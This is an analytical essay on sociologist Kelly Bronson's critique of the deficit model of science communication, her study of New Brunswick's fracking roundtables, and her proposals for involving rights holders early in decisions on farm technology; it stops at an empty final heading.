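# Kelly Bronson on power, expertise and public participation in technology governance

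## Why Bronson rejects the deficit model, and whom Bronson counts as an expert

Kelly Bronson is a sociologist at the University of Ottawa who studies how societies make decisions about new technologies and who gets to take part. The university's profile, *Kelly Bronson*, lists degrees in biology and laboratory work in genetics and plant biology at Queen's University, followed by a master's degree in the sociology of technology from the University of Saskatchewan and a doctorate in communication and cultural studies from York University in Toronto. Before moving to Ottawa, Bronson directed a programme at St. Thomas University in New Brunswick in science and technology studies, the social study of how scientific knowledge and technologies come about. She now holds the Canada Research Chair in Science and Society, a federally funded professorship, and often advises people in government, including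 the minister responsible for AI and the federal privacy commissioner's office. Her research began with genetically modified crops and has since expanded to AI. In PolCommTech's podcast episode *The Environment and AI with Kelly Bronson* (2026), she discussed AI's environmental effects as a matter of justice.

One argument runs through this work. It has four steps:

1. Technologies embody values. A design favours some people and some ways of living over others.
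2. Technical framing hides those values. When officials treat a dispute as a matter for science alone, choices about purpose and benefit drop out of sight.
3. Specialists are poorly placed to judge social effects. Training in genetics or engineering does not teach anyone what a technology will do to a farming town.
4. Affected publics, the groups of people who will live with the consequences, should therefore take part early, while the purpose and design are still open.

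In *Smart Farming*, Bronson (2018) draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner for the first premise, that an innovation solves a design problem but also rearranges society, giving power and authority to some people at the expense of others. One example is Roundup Ready canola, which Bronson studied early on. The American company Monsanto engineered it to survive the company's own herbicide, Roundup, so that farmers can spray a whole field without killing the crop. The seed also comes with a contract and a patent. In 1998 Monsanto took the Prairie farmer Percy Schmeiser to court for growing the canola without paying for it. Schmeiser answered that the seed had contaminated his land. According to *Analysis of organic farmers vs Monsanto* (Bronson 2009), a reprint of the essay *What We Talk about When We Talk about Biotechnology*, the Supreme Court of Canada treated the case as a plain patent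 matter and sided with the company.

That ruling also shows what Bronson means by hidden values. A patent court decides who owns an invention, and a food regulator decides whether a product is safe, but neither has reason to ask whether a few companies should control seed. Bronson calls the general pattern scientization, which means treating a dispute about values and interests as if scientific evidence alone could settle it.

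The third premise is harder to establish. Darrin Qualman, a farm policy expert whom Bronson interviewed, offered an argument for it. Government assessors evaluate each agricultural technology separately and find that each one improves a farmer's income. But Qualman said that with all the technologies combined, the farmer's net income is zero, as it had been in Canada for decades. If that is right, assessors were missing the effect that mattered most to farmers. But an economist could also have found it by studying the whole system instead of its parts. The argument supports consulting a wider range of specialists at least as well as it supports consulting farmers. To get from the third premise to the fourth, Bronson needs a further reason to think that affected people have something to contribute or are owed a hearing.

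### The deficit model and the evidence against it

Bronson argues mainly against the deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology because they lack scientific knowledge, so that informing them will win their support. *(Re)Producing Power* (Bronson, 2016), an article about public roundtables on fracking, gives genetically modified food as the Canadian example. For decades the federal government and the biotechnology industry tried to teach the public that such food was safe. Bronson writes that they wanted to win public support for an industry in which the government was already investing.

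The same thinking shaped the dispute over labelling genetically modified food. In 2001 the government caused a public outcry by deciding not to label food with genetically modified ingredients, even though, by Bronson's account, polls found 95% of Canadians in favour of labels. Officials and companies replied that labelling would be too difficult and that uninformed shoppers would do the industry needless damage. Bronson was working in the genetics laboratory at Queen's around this time and heard a similar view from other scientists, who reasoned that nobody had proved anything wrong with the science, so people who disliked the technology must be ignorant or irrational. Yet in 2001 the Royal Society of Canada, one of the country's leading scientific bodies, reported that food biotechnology carried potential risks to health and the environment.

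Bronson has an empirical and a political objection to the model, and they depend on different evidence. The empirical objection is that people with a good scientific education are just as likely to protest against a technology as anyone else. Bronson's 2016 article bases this claim on the 2009 essay, which came out of two years of fieldwork in Saskatchewan. In January 2002, two organic farmers in the province had filed a claim against Monsanto Canada on behalf of its certified organic grain farmers. They alleged that engineered canola had spread so widely, through drifting seed and pollen, that they could no longer sell their own canola as organic. Bronson moved to Saskatchewan and interviewed 20 people in and around the case. Almost half had studied natural sciences. They were comfortable discussing the state of safety testing, and none of the farmers spoke against the science of biotechnology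 as such. They objected to corporate ownership of seed and land, the rising price of chemicals and machinery, and the decline of rural communities.

Bronson's interviews show that a person may understand genetics and still oppose a genetically modified crop, which refutes the idea that knowledge by itself removes opposition. They cannot show that educated people are "just as likely" to protest, because Bronson sought out people connected with a lawsuit and had no comparison group. The essay's biographical note also describes Bronson as a dedicated activist for food sovereignty, the claimed right of peoples to define how they produce and consume food, so we should expect some sympathy with the farmers. Bronson does cite a 1995 British analysis by Evans and Durant, in which groups with considerable scientific knowledge were among the sharpest critics of particular applications. This is better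 evidence, but it doesn't establish that educated people are "just as likely" to protest either.

American data on genetically modified food are more consistent with the deficit model. In 2014, surveys by the Pew Research Center and the American Association for the Advancement of Science found that 88% of the association's scientists thought such food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with more extreme opposition tended to score lower on tests of scientific knowledge while rating their own understanding higher. Most American objectors also give different reasons from the Saskatchewan farmers. In a 2018 International Food Information Council survey, 85% of people who avoided bioengineered food gave human health as a reason. An organic grower in a lawsuit and a wary shopper may oppose the same product for entirely different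 reasons, and Bronson's interviews are evidence only about the grower.

Besley and Yeo raised a more general challenge in July 2026, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*. They argue that research on science communication has established less than many critics of the model suppose. It shows that textbook knowledge, such as knowing that the Earth goes around the Sun, is only weakly related to favourable attitudes to science. Besley and Yeo think it is wrong to make the much larger claim that information does not change minds, though it is easy to slide from one to the other. In *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, for example, Toomey and Elliott (2026) invoke decades of scholarship showing that facts alone do not change minds. Besley and Yeo argue that substantial evidence shows well-designed communication can change beliefs and feelings,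 even when it runs only one way. To do so, it has to address risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, whether the audience is able to act, and whether the source deserves trust. Changes in behaviour often accompany the changes in belief.

A weak correlation between knowledge and attitudes fits the view that ignorance explains little of the opposition to a technology. But Bronson's 2016 article also repeats the charge that efforts based on the deficit model do not work, which now looks too sweeping as a general verdict on public information. A Canadian campaign that explained how gene transfer works would probably have changed few minds, but one that explained what regulators had tested, what they still did not know and who stood to profit might have changed more, whether for or against the technology.

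Bronson's political objection, which still holds, is that the deficit model makes people with credentials the only source of information and authority, so a citizen's concern counts only if it can pass for a scientific one. The result is technocracy, decision-making by people chosen for their technical training. The Saskatchewan farmers described being shut out in this way. They had written to provincial and federal politicians and held forums and protests, and the National Farmers Union had staged a boycott of Roundup. The farmers told Bronson that they went to court, where at least one of them expected to lose, because nobody would listen to their cultural and social objections.

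Even if the government's campaigns had persuaded every Canadian to trust genetically modified food, they would not have answered the farmers' question about who should control seed. The farmers' political objection would have become more pressing, because politicians would have had even less reason to address it.

Bronson's critique of the deficit model needs narrowing, because informing people does not in itself take any authority away from them. A government can run an information campaign and then hold a vote. Communicators can also try to help people weigh scientific advice against their own interests, or help scientists understand what a community wants. Bronson's real target is the campaign whose conclusion officials have settled in advance. Suldovsky (2016) takes a similar position in *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?*, arguing that the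 most compelling explanation for the model's persistence is the absolute privilege people grant to science as a way of knowing, but that the model has a necessary but not sufficient role in science communication. Bronson would probably not object, having written that only "the most anti-science zealots" would deny the value of evidence in policy.

### Three reasons for including non-specialists

If people with credentials should not be the only authority, the grounds for including others matter, because different grounds justify different powers. Non-specialists may know facts that bear on the decision, and can then correct a scientist. They may know their community's needs and values better than any official does, which lets them say which measurements are worth making but not correct the measurements themselves. Or they may have a right to a say whatever they know, which works more like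 a vote, since nobody has to pass a test to use it.

The best-known case of non-specialists with relevant facts comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, whose *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, about the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986 thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium on the British uplands. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms came under restriction. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne wrote. The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline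 clay soils, which bind caesium chemically. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept taking it up and lambs kept eating the plants.

The farmers did not catch the soil error, which became apparent only over the next two years, but they knew about sheep and grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures until the caesium levels dropped. The farmers knew that the flocks would strip the scarce valley grass within days, which would harm the next breeding cycle. Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. They spread it on plots of fellside in different concentrations and fenced sheep in on each plot. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway,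 but later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

On another question, the farmers did fairly well without special technical knowledge. Many suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. Scientists insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers remembered the secrecy after the fire and judged the authorities by their record.

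Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept Wynne's findings and use them to argue for a limit. They say the farmers had contributory expertise, meaning enough skill to add to the science itself, and in some respects had more of it than the ministry's scientists. The scientists lacked, or would not use, interactional expertise, meaning enough grasp of the farmers' field to talk with them and learn from them. Only one side needs interactional expertise for the two kinds of knowledge to combine. If neither side has it, Collins and Evans suggest that someone who understands both fields should speak for the weaker party.

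Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as an oxymoron. In their view, the Cumbrian sheep farmers were experts without certificates, who had learned what they knew through long specialised work. Such people are found in small groups, not throughout the population, so the Cumbrian case doesn't support letting the public at large settle technical questions. Collins and Evans argue that sociologists of science had shown why decisions should extend beyond certified scientists but not where to stop, which they call the Problem of Extension. They draw the line between specialists in the matter at hand and everyone else, with or without degrees, so a physicist has no more authority on sheep than a plumber does. Citizens keep their political rights as stakeholders, but those rights belong to a separate part of the decision. In a later handbook chapter, Collins and Evans described the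 theory as a way to argue against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

Bronson's second premise gives a partial answer. To separate the technical part of a decision from the political part, someone first has to decide which questions are technical, and values can influence that choice. How far canola pollen travels is a question for specialists, but whether its arrival in an organic field counts as damage, and who should pay for it, are not. Collins and Evans could accept this and still insist that only specialists should answer the question about how far pollen travels.

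How much their limit matters to Bronson depends on which of the three reasons she needs for her case. Her case does rely partly on lay knowledge, meaning what people without scientific credentials know from their work, place or experience. She takes from Wynne the complaint that policy-makers have equated expertise with the stated, factual knowledge of credentialed scientists, and Qualman's argument about farm income is a factual claim that assessors had overlooked. But neither the 2009 essay nor the 2016 article contains anything like the bentonite experiment, where non-specialists disagreed with the specialists about what would happen and were proved right.

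Bronson's argument relies more on needs and values. Nettie Wiebe, whom Bronson interviewed in Saskatchewan, opposed biotechnology by appealing to culturally appropriate food and food for everybody, values that no laboratory result could confirm or refute. Bronson also invokes rights through the idea of food sovereignty, and they become more prominent by 2018, when Bronson uses the term "rights holders" in a title. The 2016 article also presents open decision-making as a practical way to reach policies that the public has confidence in.

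So Bronson can accept most of what Collins and Evans say about expertise, because a farmer's claim to a say over who controls seed does not depend on being an expert in anything. That claim also gives the farmer no authority on whether the food is toxic. Bronson often writes about citizens' "knowledge and concern" together, which makes this limit easy to miss.

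## How the New Brunswick fracking roundtables kept decisions with specialists

Bronson's 2016 study of the New Brunswick Energy Institute is her main evidence that a government can invite people to meetings to be heard without giving them more power. The province set up the institute in 2013, during a dispute over hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Companies frack by pumping water, sand and chemicals deep underground to crack shale rock and release natural gas.

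The dispute had begun three years earlier, when the government gave the Houston company Southwestern Energy (SWN) exploration rights over more than a million hectares. The New Brunswick Commission on Hydraulic Fracturing, which a later government appointed, reported in *The Findings* (2016) that a group of 50 people organised an opposition rally in November 2010 and that 1,500 people attended another the following August. By November 2011 a petition against shale gas had 16,840 signatures. On 17 October 2013 members of the Elsipogtog First Nation, a Mi'kmaq community, were involved in a standoff over SWN's exploration that turned violent, and pictures of burning police cars made international news.

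The institute was the idea of Louis LaPierre, a professor at the Université de Moncton who had toured the province in 2012 to hear people's views on shale gas regulation. The Conservative government made him the institute's first chair. One of its two main bodies, the Energy Roundtable, was the forum for public dialogue. Its 16 listed members included people from farming, business, medicine, First Nations, an environmental group and two gas companies. The other body, the Scientific Advisory Council, consisted of natural scientists and other specialists. In *Uncertainty, Public Engagement and Trust*, a doctoral dissertation on the controversy, Nourallah (2023) describes the council as the institute's board of directors, with oversight of the roundtable's deliberations.

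The institute invited Bronson to take part, but she declined because she had just moved to the province and did not know the local debate. She asked to study the roundtable instead. The executives gave her recordings of all three meetings, held in August 2013, October 2013 and March 2014, and let her observe the last two. She and an assistant produced 161 pages of transcripts, which she coded inductively, drawing her themes from the text instead of a fixed list. As she coded, she asked how the structure of the meetings helped or hindered particular views, how far technical matters dominated, and what the speakers took for granted.

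### Who set the agenda and chose the research

LaPierre chose the roundtable's members himself. They were there to represent interest groups, but Bronson points out that they were well-educated professionals in a province where many people have little formal education. Two members came from First Nations, though neither was from Elsipogtog.

At the first meeting, members were told that they were not experts compared with the council, which LaPierre called "the brains" of the institute. He said the council would consider issues from the roundtable, as well as from government and industry. But he also told members to take the council's research back to their constituents, which made them messengers. Their other instructions were vague. At various times they were told to receive questions from the public, review the council's documents, "assess" and "facilitate", but not what to assess or facilitate.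 At the third meeting, one member still had no sense of "what we're being asked to do as a roundtable".

At both meetings Bronson observed, the executives spoke, an outside expert gave a presentation, and a short question period followed, which members used mostly to ask for clarification. Members had little time to talk among themselves. When one asked whether the roundtable would ever see the council's conversations or recommendations, LaPierre replied that it would see only the recommendations. Bronson found no sign that the institute changed direction because of anything a member said.

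The clearest example is a two-year study of the water in household wells. In March 2014 a member asked how the institute decided which projects to fund. David Besner, who had replaced LaPierre, said the study began as an unsolicited proposal from Kerry MacQuarrie, an academic on the council, and that the council made the decision. He then asked for other questions. Another council member, Maurice Dusseault, defended the study on scientific grounds. He said methane rises in bursts, so a well can test low one hour and high the next, and repeated sampling of 15 selected wells would help scientists understand how deep methane reaches the surface. That is a good reason to do the study, but it does not answer the member's question about how funding decisions were made. Members then questioned MacQuarrie at length about sampling, access, privacy and how the public would learn the results. Work was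 due to start within weeks, and Bronson could not tell from the transcript whether anyone used their advice.

The choice of topic is harder to fault. *A Matter of Trust* (2016), Stewart Fast's case study of Kent County and Elsipogtog, drew on interviews and telephone surveys with residents and found that water contamination was consistently the most important influence on their views of fracking. A roundtable with full control of the budget might well have funded the same project. Bronson's example therefore shows that members had no part in the decision, but not that the council ignored the public's concerns.

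### What counted as a risk

The institute's idea of risk also limited what members could discuss. LaPierre and the invited speakers treated risk as something that scientists measure and governments then manage through regulation, and no one at the meetings questioned this definition. Bronson thinks it also implies that fracking is beneficial unless existing measurements prove it dangerous. She objects that the effects of fracking depend on local geology and society, so nobody can measure all of them in advance.

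Several concerns raised elsewhere in the province never came up at the roundtable. The chief medical officer of health had drawn attention to the possible effects of a gas boom that brings large temporary workforces into rural areas and then ends, including sexually transmitted disease, family breakdown, domestic violence and stress-related illness. Indigenous activists described water as a life force, while a council member at the roundtable talked about effects on "water recreation". Other activists feared that fracking would give more power to large corporations in a province where Irving Oil had long dominated the energy industry.

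A technical definition of risk explains some of these omissions better than others. Corporate power and the cultural meaning of water do not fit easily into a risk assessment. But health researchers routinely count infections and cases of domestic violence, both of which a physician had raised. The institute was leaving out measurable harms outside the natural sciences. It could have corrected that by adding public health specialists to the council, without involving more citizens. This would have done much less for the Indigenous activists, whose disagreement was about what water is for.

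One council member, a scientist with authority over the roundtable, openly told it which concerns to leave out. The speaker said that people east of Red Deer, Alberta, lived "fairly easily" with gas wells on their land, and that members should deal with real issues, not "phony" ones made up by "ideologically driven" people. The speaker's authority made these remarks a warning as well as an opinion.

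The members also made little progress in discussing alternatives to gas. In October 2013 one member suggested that the province might be putting too much into gas. Besner agreed that this was possible, but then raised the limits of the energy storage that wind and solar power need, and invited Dusseault to comment. This shifted the discussion from what kind of energy the province should want to storage technology, and it went no further. At the same meeting two employees of NB Power, the provincial electricity company, presented on smart grids and renewable energy, but Besner skipped the questions so that the group could get to lunch sooner.

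Bronson takes these exchanges, and a March 2014 presentation on the economic benefits of an oil pipeline, as signs that the organisers were already committed to fossil fuels. The evidence is mixed. Storage is a real constraint on renewable energy, and a late lunch is a weak sign of the organisers' views. Bronson also writes that members adopted the pipeline company's economic framing, but the member she quotes was asking whether the promised benefits were real gains or just payments that landowners would use for their property taxes. It is safer to conclude that members heard about alternatives to gas but never had a proper chance to compare them.

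Bronson calls the overall pattern scientization. LaPierre had learned on his tour that many people did not believe the government would do what it said. The institute's founders responded by promising independent, peer-reviewed science, reasoning that people would trust science because it stands outside politics. But better geology does not resolve doubts about whether officials will enforce their own rules. Scientization also hid a political choice, because once the discussion was about how to measure the risks of gas, nobody had to defend the decision to pursue gas.

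Bronson goes further and argues that even factual work on water rests on a value commitment, such as treating water as a resource. This seems too strong. A methane reading from a well is the same whether or not a person considers water sacred. Values matter when people decide which wells to test, what else to study and how much methane is acceptable.

The institute based its claim to integrity on science, so it depended heavily on its leaders' credentials. LaPierre resigned in September 2013 after Radio-Canada questioned his qualifications. He had claimed a doctorate in ecology, but his doctorate was in education. Nourallah reports that the province later defended his earlier work by saying that science had never been part of his job on shale gas. Yet LaPierre had told the roundtable in August that the institute had a "science focus". Bronson mentions the false credentials only in an endnote,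 but they deserve more attention because they gave the public a reason to distrust the institute regardless of how the roundtable worked.

### How much three meetings can prove

Bronson's evidence is strongest on procedure, because the transcripts record who chose the well-water study and how Besner answered the question about it. Her evidence is weaker on what the members thought. She reports no interviews with them and infers shared assumptions partly from what nobody said. Members may have kept quiet because they agreed, deferred to the scientists, were short of time, or expected to settle the matter elsewhere. Her works cited include a November 2013 CBC news story about a First Nations member who resigned from the institute, but her article never discusses the resignation, a form of dissent that a transcript can easily miss.

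Bronson also cites hearing no raised voices as evidence that no deliberation took place. But deliberation means weighing other perspectives and being willing to change position, which people can do quietly. The calm is still striking, since the October meeting took place four days after the violence over SWN's exploration. Her better evidence is that members had so little time for discussion and that the institute apparently never changed course.

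Because Bronson studied a single institution, she cannot tell which of its features caused the damage. A comparison with Nova Scotia might have helped separate the effects of relying on experts from the effects of letting one chair choose everybody. The mandate of the Nova Scotia Independent Panel on Hydraulic Fracturing also called for technical experts, but the public was to have input into the panel's creation, and the review included public consultations.

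Bronson writes that the institute provided "much-needed" scientific information on fracking, and that she did not set out to discredit the institute or its information. She also cites the 2016 New Brunswick Commission on Hydraulic Fracturing in support of her findings, but the passage she quotes does not quite fit. She applies its remark about expert panels that study fracking "from a technical and scientific perspective" to earlier public engagement in New Brunswick, including the roundtables. In the original passage, the commission was contrasting itself with "other independent commissions" and did not mention the roundtables.

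Other parts of the commission's report support Bronson's argument more strongly. The three commissioners met 228 people and received 135 submissions, and they concluded that the dispute "isn't just about the science" but about how far residents trusted government and the resource industry. They also reviewed the government's earlier engagement sessions. Opponents thought officials had held these only as a formality, but the officials had felt powerless in front of angry crowds, and the companies said they could not tell their story properly. Specialists therefore do not seem to have simply dominated citizens. The commissioners also heard that residents wanted objective evidence about health and the environment from a source they could trust. They recommended an independent research network as well as a broader community conversation, so they evidently did not think that commissioning science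 had been the mistake.

Nourallah's chapter in *Democratizing Risk Governance* (2023), edited by Monica Gattinger, covers the whole controversy from 2007 to 2017 and draws on 17 interviews and 439 newspaper articles. Nourallah identified ten major engagement initiatives, including the institute's roundtables. She found that opponents used these initiatives to change the question from how to develop shale gas safely to whether fracking was socially acceptable.

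The opponents relied heavily on lay knowledge, much of it about how the province had treated people before. Some pointed to Penobsquis, where about 60 wells had gone dry in an area of potash mining and gas exploration. The cause was in dispute, but the province had to truck in water for several years. Others doubted that small municipal treatment systems could handle fracking wastewater. Like the Cumbrian farmers who remembered the secrecy after the Sellafield fire, they judged the authorities by their record. The Liberals, who had promised a moratorium on fracking, defeated the Conservatives in the 2014 election. They imposed the moratorium that December and extended it indefinitely in 2016.

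This complicates Bronson's conclusion that public participation can reproduce existing power. It did so inside the institute, where specialists kept control of the research and most of the agenda, but in the province as a whole, the people whose concerns the roundtable had left out got the result they wanted. Heather Millar, a political scientist who also studied the case, concluded in a 2018 presentation, *Policy Responses and Public Resistance to Hydraulic Fracturing and Wind Energy*, that policy expertise does not necessarily teach officials what is politically feasible. Organisers who keep awkward questions out of a forum may be less prepared for them.

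Nourallah thinks the engagement process appears to have increased mistrust of the authorities. But she did not set out to judge how well each exercise worked, so her chapter cannot show how much of the mistrust came from the roundtables and how much from LaPierre's false credentials or the conflict over exploration.

The institute's failures suggest that members of a forum need to know what their job is, have time to talk to each other, and be able to influence research before the money is committed. Bronson did not study a forum that met these conditions. A roundtable with a vote on research might have made better decisions, or it might have funded the same well-water study or deadlocked between the gas companies and the environmentalists. The commissioners instead held private conversations, most of them at least an hour long, but still had less contact with Indigenous people than they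 had hoped. Mi'kmaq and Maliseet people told them that they did not want to discuss fracking until the province had done more to repair its relationship with their nations.

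## Who should take part, and how early

In a 2018 article, two years after the roundtable study, Bronson set out how she thought a government should involve people in decisions about a new technology. The article is about smart farming, in which sensors, software and large datasets guide decisions on the farm. The Canadian government was putting public money into it, and Bronson wanted "rights holders" to help decide what the money was for while designers could still change their designs.

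### Rights holders and stakeholders

Bronson uses "stakeholder" for anyone with a stake in the innovation process, which would include both a gas company and the family living beside its well. Rights holders are a smaller group, the people whose livelihood is inseparable from a governance decision. She offers this definition tentatively, and it gives odd results in some cases.

A small farmer easily counts as a rights holder. If public research produces only machines that pay for themselves over thousands of acres, a farmer with 300 acres may have to sell up. But a farmer with 10,000 acres also lives by farming, and a new rule on seed or machinery could ruin that business too. Bronson later adds a condition that separates the two farmers, which is that responsible innovation should give priority to rights holders whom earlier decisions left out.

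A farm labourer fits the definition at least as well as a farmer, because automation could eliminate the job and the labourer has no land to sell. Bronson mentions this danger, but her advice on recruitment names only small landholders and alternative producers. Labourers would need places of their own, because a weeding robot may keep a small vegetable farm in business by replacing the people who weed it.

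An urban consumer eats what farmers grow but does not earn a living from it, so the consumer is a stakeholder rather than a rights holder. If "livelihood" included having enough to eat, everyone would be a rights holder and the term would be useless.

The most awkward case is a seed company's laboratory technician whose job depends on the approval of a new crop. The technician meets the definition as written, although Bronson clearly does not have seed companies in mind. Technicians have little power themselves, so working for the powerful side is a weak reason to exclude them. But the company already argues for approval, and so for the technician's job, whereas there may be nobody in the room arguing for the labourer's. On this reading, people whose livelihoods are threatened should be heard, with priority for those whom nobody else represents.

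Bronson's own recommendations go beyond the definition. Under the heading of involving rights holders, she tells decision-makers to recruit "a range of end users and citizens", which brings consumers back into the group. There is a good reason to include them, since Bronson also argues that publicly funded technology should serve society as a whole. But people have that claim as citizens and taxpayers, and it calls for a different kind of panel. Farmers fell from 32% of Canada's population in 1931 to 2% in 2006, according to Bronson's *Responsible to whom?* (2015), an earlier article on the history of seed research. A jury of 24 people that mirrored the population would contain, on average, fewer than one farmer. Organisers who want to hear from rights holders have to seek them out, and they can't then present the result as the view of the Canadian public.

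### What happened to Canadian seed

Bronson bases her case for starting early on that history of seed research. She takes much of the history from Brewster Kneen's *The Rape of Canola* and Devlin Kuyek's *Lords of Poison*, whose titles strongly suggest that both writers are critical of agribusiness.

In the early twentieth century, private companies saw little profit in breeding crops for Canada, which had a small farming population spread over very different climates, so the federal government paid for plant breeding at universities. Many of the breeders came from farms and still visited working ones. Under the Seeds Act of 1923, the government licensed a new variety only if it proved better than the best one on the market, and farmers took part in the committees that decided this. Farmers also multiplied the new seed for distribution and saved seed from their own harvests.

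By the middle of the century the breeders were concentrating on yield, which they raised partly by developing hybrids. A breeder pollinates plants with their own pollen for several generations to get uniform inbred lines, then crosses the lines to produce plants that yield more, an effect known as hybrid vigour. But seed saved from a hybrid crop grows into very uneven plants, so a farmer who wants the same result has to buy new seed. A field of genetically uniform plants is also more vulnerable than a mixed one, and the hybrids needed fertilisers, pesticides and often irrigation to reach their high yields.

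Chemical companies therefore gained from research that the public had paid for. Canadian spending on farm pesticides doubled between 1980 and 1990. The companies then moved into the seed business, with deals worth more than US$18 billion worldwide between 1997 and 1999. They sold seed and herbicide as a pair, as Monsanto did with Roundup Ready canola. By 1999, 78% of the genetically engineered crops planted worldwide were of this kind. Meanwhile, larger farms absorbed many smaller ones that could not take on the cost and risk of the new methods.

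Bronson stresses that the breeders never meant to push anyone off the land. Henry Wallace, an American pioneer of hybrid corn, hoped to give farmers the control over output that corporations already had. But the Canadian government did want fewer farms. In 1969 its Task Force on Agriculture foresaw a "substantial reduction in the number of farms", with farms merging into units large enough to be better managed, and Bronson herself describes this as a policy goal. Small farmers would have needed to win the argument in Parliament, because a panel advising plant breeders could not have overturned that policy.

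The dates also make it hard to argue that seed was the main cause. By Bronson's account, the number of farms had been falling since 1936, yet in the late 1970s two-thirds of Canadian agriculture still depended on uncertified seed or seed that came from farmers. Hybrids that farmers had to buy again each year therefore can't explain much of the decline up to then. Tractors and low crop prices are more likely causes.

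Farmers also took part in the early seed system. They served on the registration committees, and some sat on the Canola Council, an industry association. From the 1970s the Western Wheat Growers Association, a farmers' group, urged farmers to acquire more land and bigger machines. Many influential farmers, like the breeders, held what Bronson calls productivist values, the assumption that the main goal of farming is higher output. The canola breeders were all white men of European descent, nearly all from Prairie farms, and they saw no need for a formal debate because they already agreed with one another. Inviting more people like them earlier would have changed very little.

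The seed history suggests that organisers have to start early, invite people who disagree about what farming is for, and put that question to them directly. But Kneen concedes that a more democratic process might have reached the same decisions, and Bronson claims only that wider involvement "may have allowed" for seeds that suited more farmers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Upstream engagement means involving the public while a technology's purpose and design are still open. Bronson wants it because technologies become harder to change as equipment, investment, laws and habits build up around them. A breeder in 1950 could change direction by selecting for different traits, but a Prairie farmer who wanted to give up engineered canola in 2000 had to deal with stray seed in the soil and perhaps with the neighbours. Organic farmers told Bronson that other people's disapproval of their weedy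 fields was one of the hardest parts of switching to organic farming.

People know least about a technology's effects when they can most easily change the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In 1950, neither farmers nor breeders could have predicted that companies would patent gene sequences or that pesticide makers would buy up the seed trade.

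Smart farming presents the same difficulty. Policy Options' *Look twice at the digital agricultural revolution* (2017), a commentary that builds on Bronson's research with Irena Knezevic, found no sign that digital tools had yet displaced people from Canada's food sector. One interviewee said the government was hiring more agronomists to check results from large datasets against conditions on the ground. A year later Bronson wrote that smart farming was, to some extent, meant to serve farmers by replacing them. Both may be true, but a panel meeting in 2017 could not have known which effect would be larger. The commentary nevertheless urged regulators to act at once, while companies and governments were still investing in the basic systems.

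This advice is reasonable if we don't expect participants to be forecasters, since some useful questions need no forecast. When breeders released the first hybrids, anyone could have asked whether a farmer could replant the seed and who would sell the chemicals it needed. Collingridge himself advised preferring choices that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly. A panel could apply this to any new farm technology by asking what it would cost a farmer to stop using it.

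### Three actions and a seeding machine

Bronson places her proposal within responsible innovation, a body of research and practice aimed at steering innovation towards socially and ethically acceptable ends. In a widely used version published in 2013, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten ask innovators to anticipate effects, include other people, examine their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. Eastwood and colleagues applied it to smart dairying in New Zealand in 2017, and Bronson adapted their suggestions for Canada. She contrasts the approach with technology assessment, which weighs a product's risks against its benefits. She would first ask what kind of society people want the product to help create.

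She recommends three actions to decision-makers:

1. Involve rights holders. Farmers, other users and citizens discuss their concerns and what they know about social and ethical risks. Bronson suggests workshops or citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence and discusses it at length. The aim is to collect criticism, not to reach consensus.
2. Engage the private sector. Officials tell the companies in joint public–industry research what the participants said they needed, in plain-language reports.
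3. Encourage feedback and mutual design. Designers and users learn from each other through open research projects, user-centred design and online comment on public-sector technologies at an early stage.

The choice of criticism over consensus follows from the seed history. A group under pressure to agree may drop the objection of its one organic grower, and that objection may be what officials most need to hear. But officials can ignore a list of criticisms more easily than a joint recommendation, because they can pick the convenient items.

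Bronson's main example of a public investment with productivist values is the CX-6 Smart Seeder, a machine for planting crops. In 2016 the federal government gave a private company $425,000 towards developing it. The machine was meant to reduce emissions, and the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, said it would also "modernize" farms and create skilled jobs. Bronson objects that it suits large farms, which can spread the cost over thousands of acres, and that a farmer without computer training could not repair it. Her source on repairs is a news story about Nebraska farmers' dispute with John Deere, so she is inferring the repair problem from another company's machines.

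She does not apply her three actions to the seeder, but a hypothetical example shows how they might work. Suppose the government had called a jury before it chose which seeding projects to fund. The members might include a grain farmer with 300 acres, another with 10,000, an organic grower, a farm labourer, a rural mechanic and a few people from towns. Officials would ask them what public money for seeding technology should achieve. The large farmer might want lower fuel and fertiliser bills, while the small farmer might want a kit that fits an existing seeder. The mechanic might ask for repair manuals and open diagnostic software, and the labourer for paid training. The members would not have to agree, and the report would record where they disagreed.

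Officials would then take the report to the manufacturer, which might agree to publish its repair manuals but say a kit for small farms would never sell. If the project went ahead, farmers with different amounts of land would test prototypes and post the faults online, and the engineers would revise the design.

None of Bronson's three actions gives participants a binding decision at any of these stages, so they could be right and still be overruled. The government could hear the jury's advice and fund the original machine anyway, and the manufacturer could read the report and change nothing. Open design could give farmers a say over the screen layout when their complaint was about the price. The New Brunswick roundtable had a similar weakness, since its members could comment on research but not choose it.

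The manufacturer's incentives are the hardest part to change. A data scientist who worked with the federal agriculture department told Bronson that companies would go "where they're gonna make the money". Bronson accepts that markets work this way, but says that public investment gives the government a chance to serve wider interests. Her argument is strongest where the government is paying. It could, for example, require grant recipients to publish repair manuals, or set aside part of a research budget for projects a jury had asked for. Bronson proposes neither, and without such measures her plan relies on goodwill. A company that develops a seeder with its own money would have even less reason to listen.

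Giving a jury the final word would create another problem, because nobody elected its members and voters can't remove them. Requiring the minister to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons, would leave the decision with someone accountable and make the jury harder to ignore.

### Whether participation changes anything

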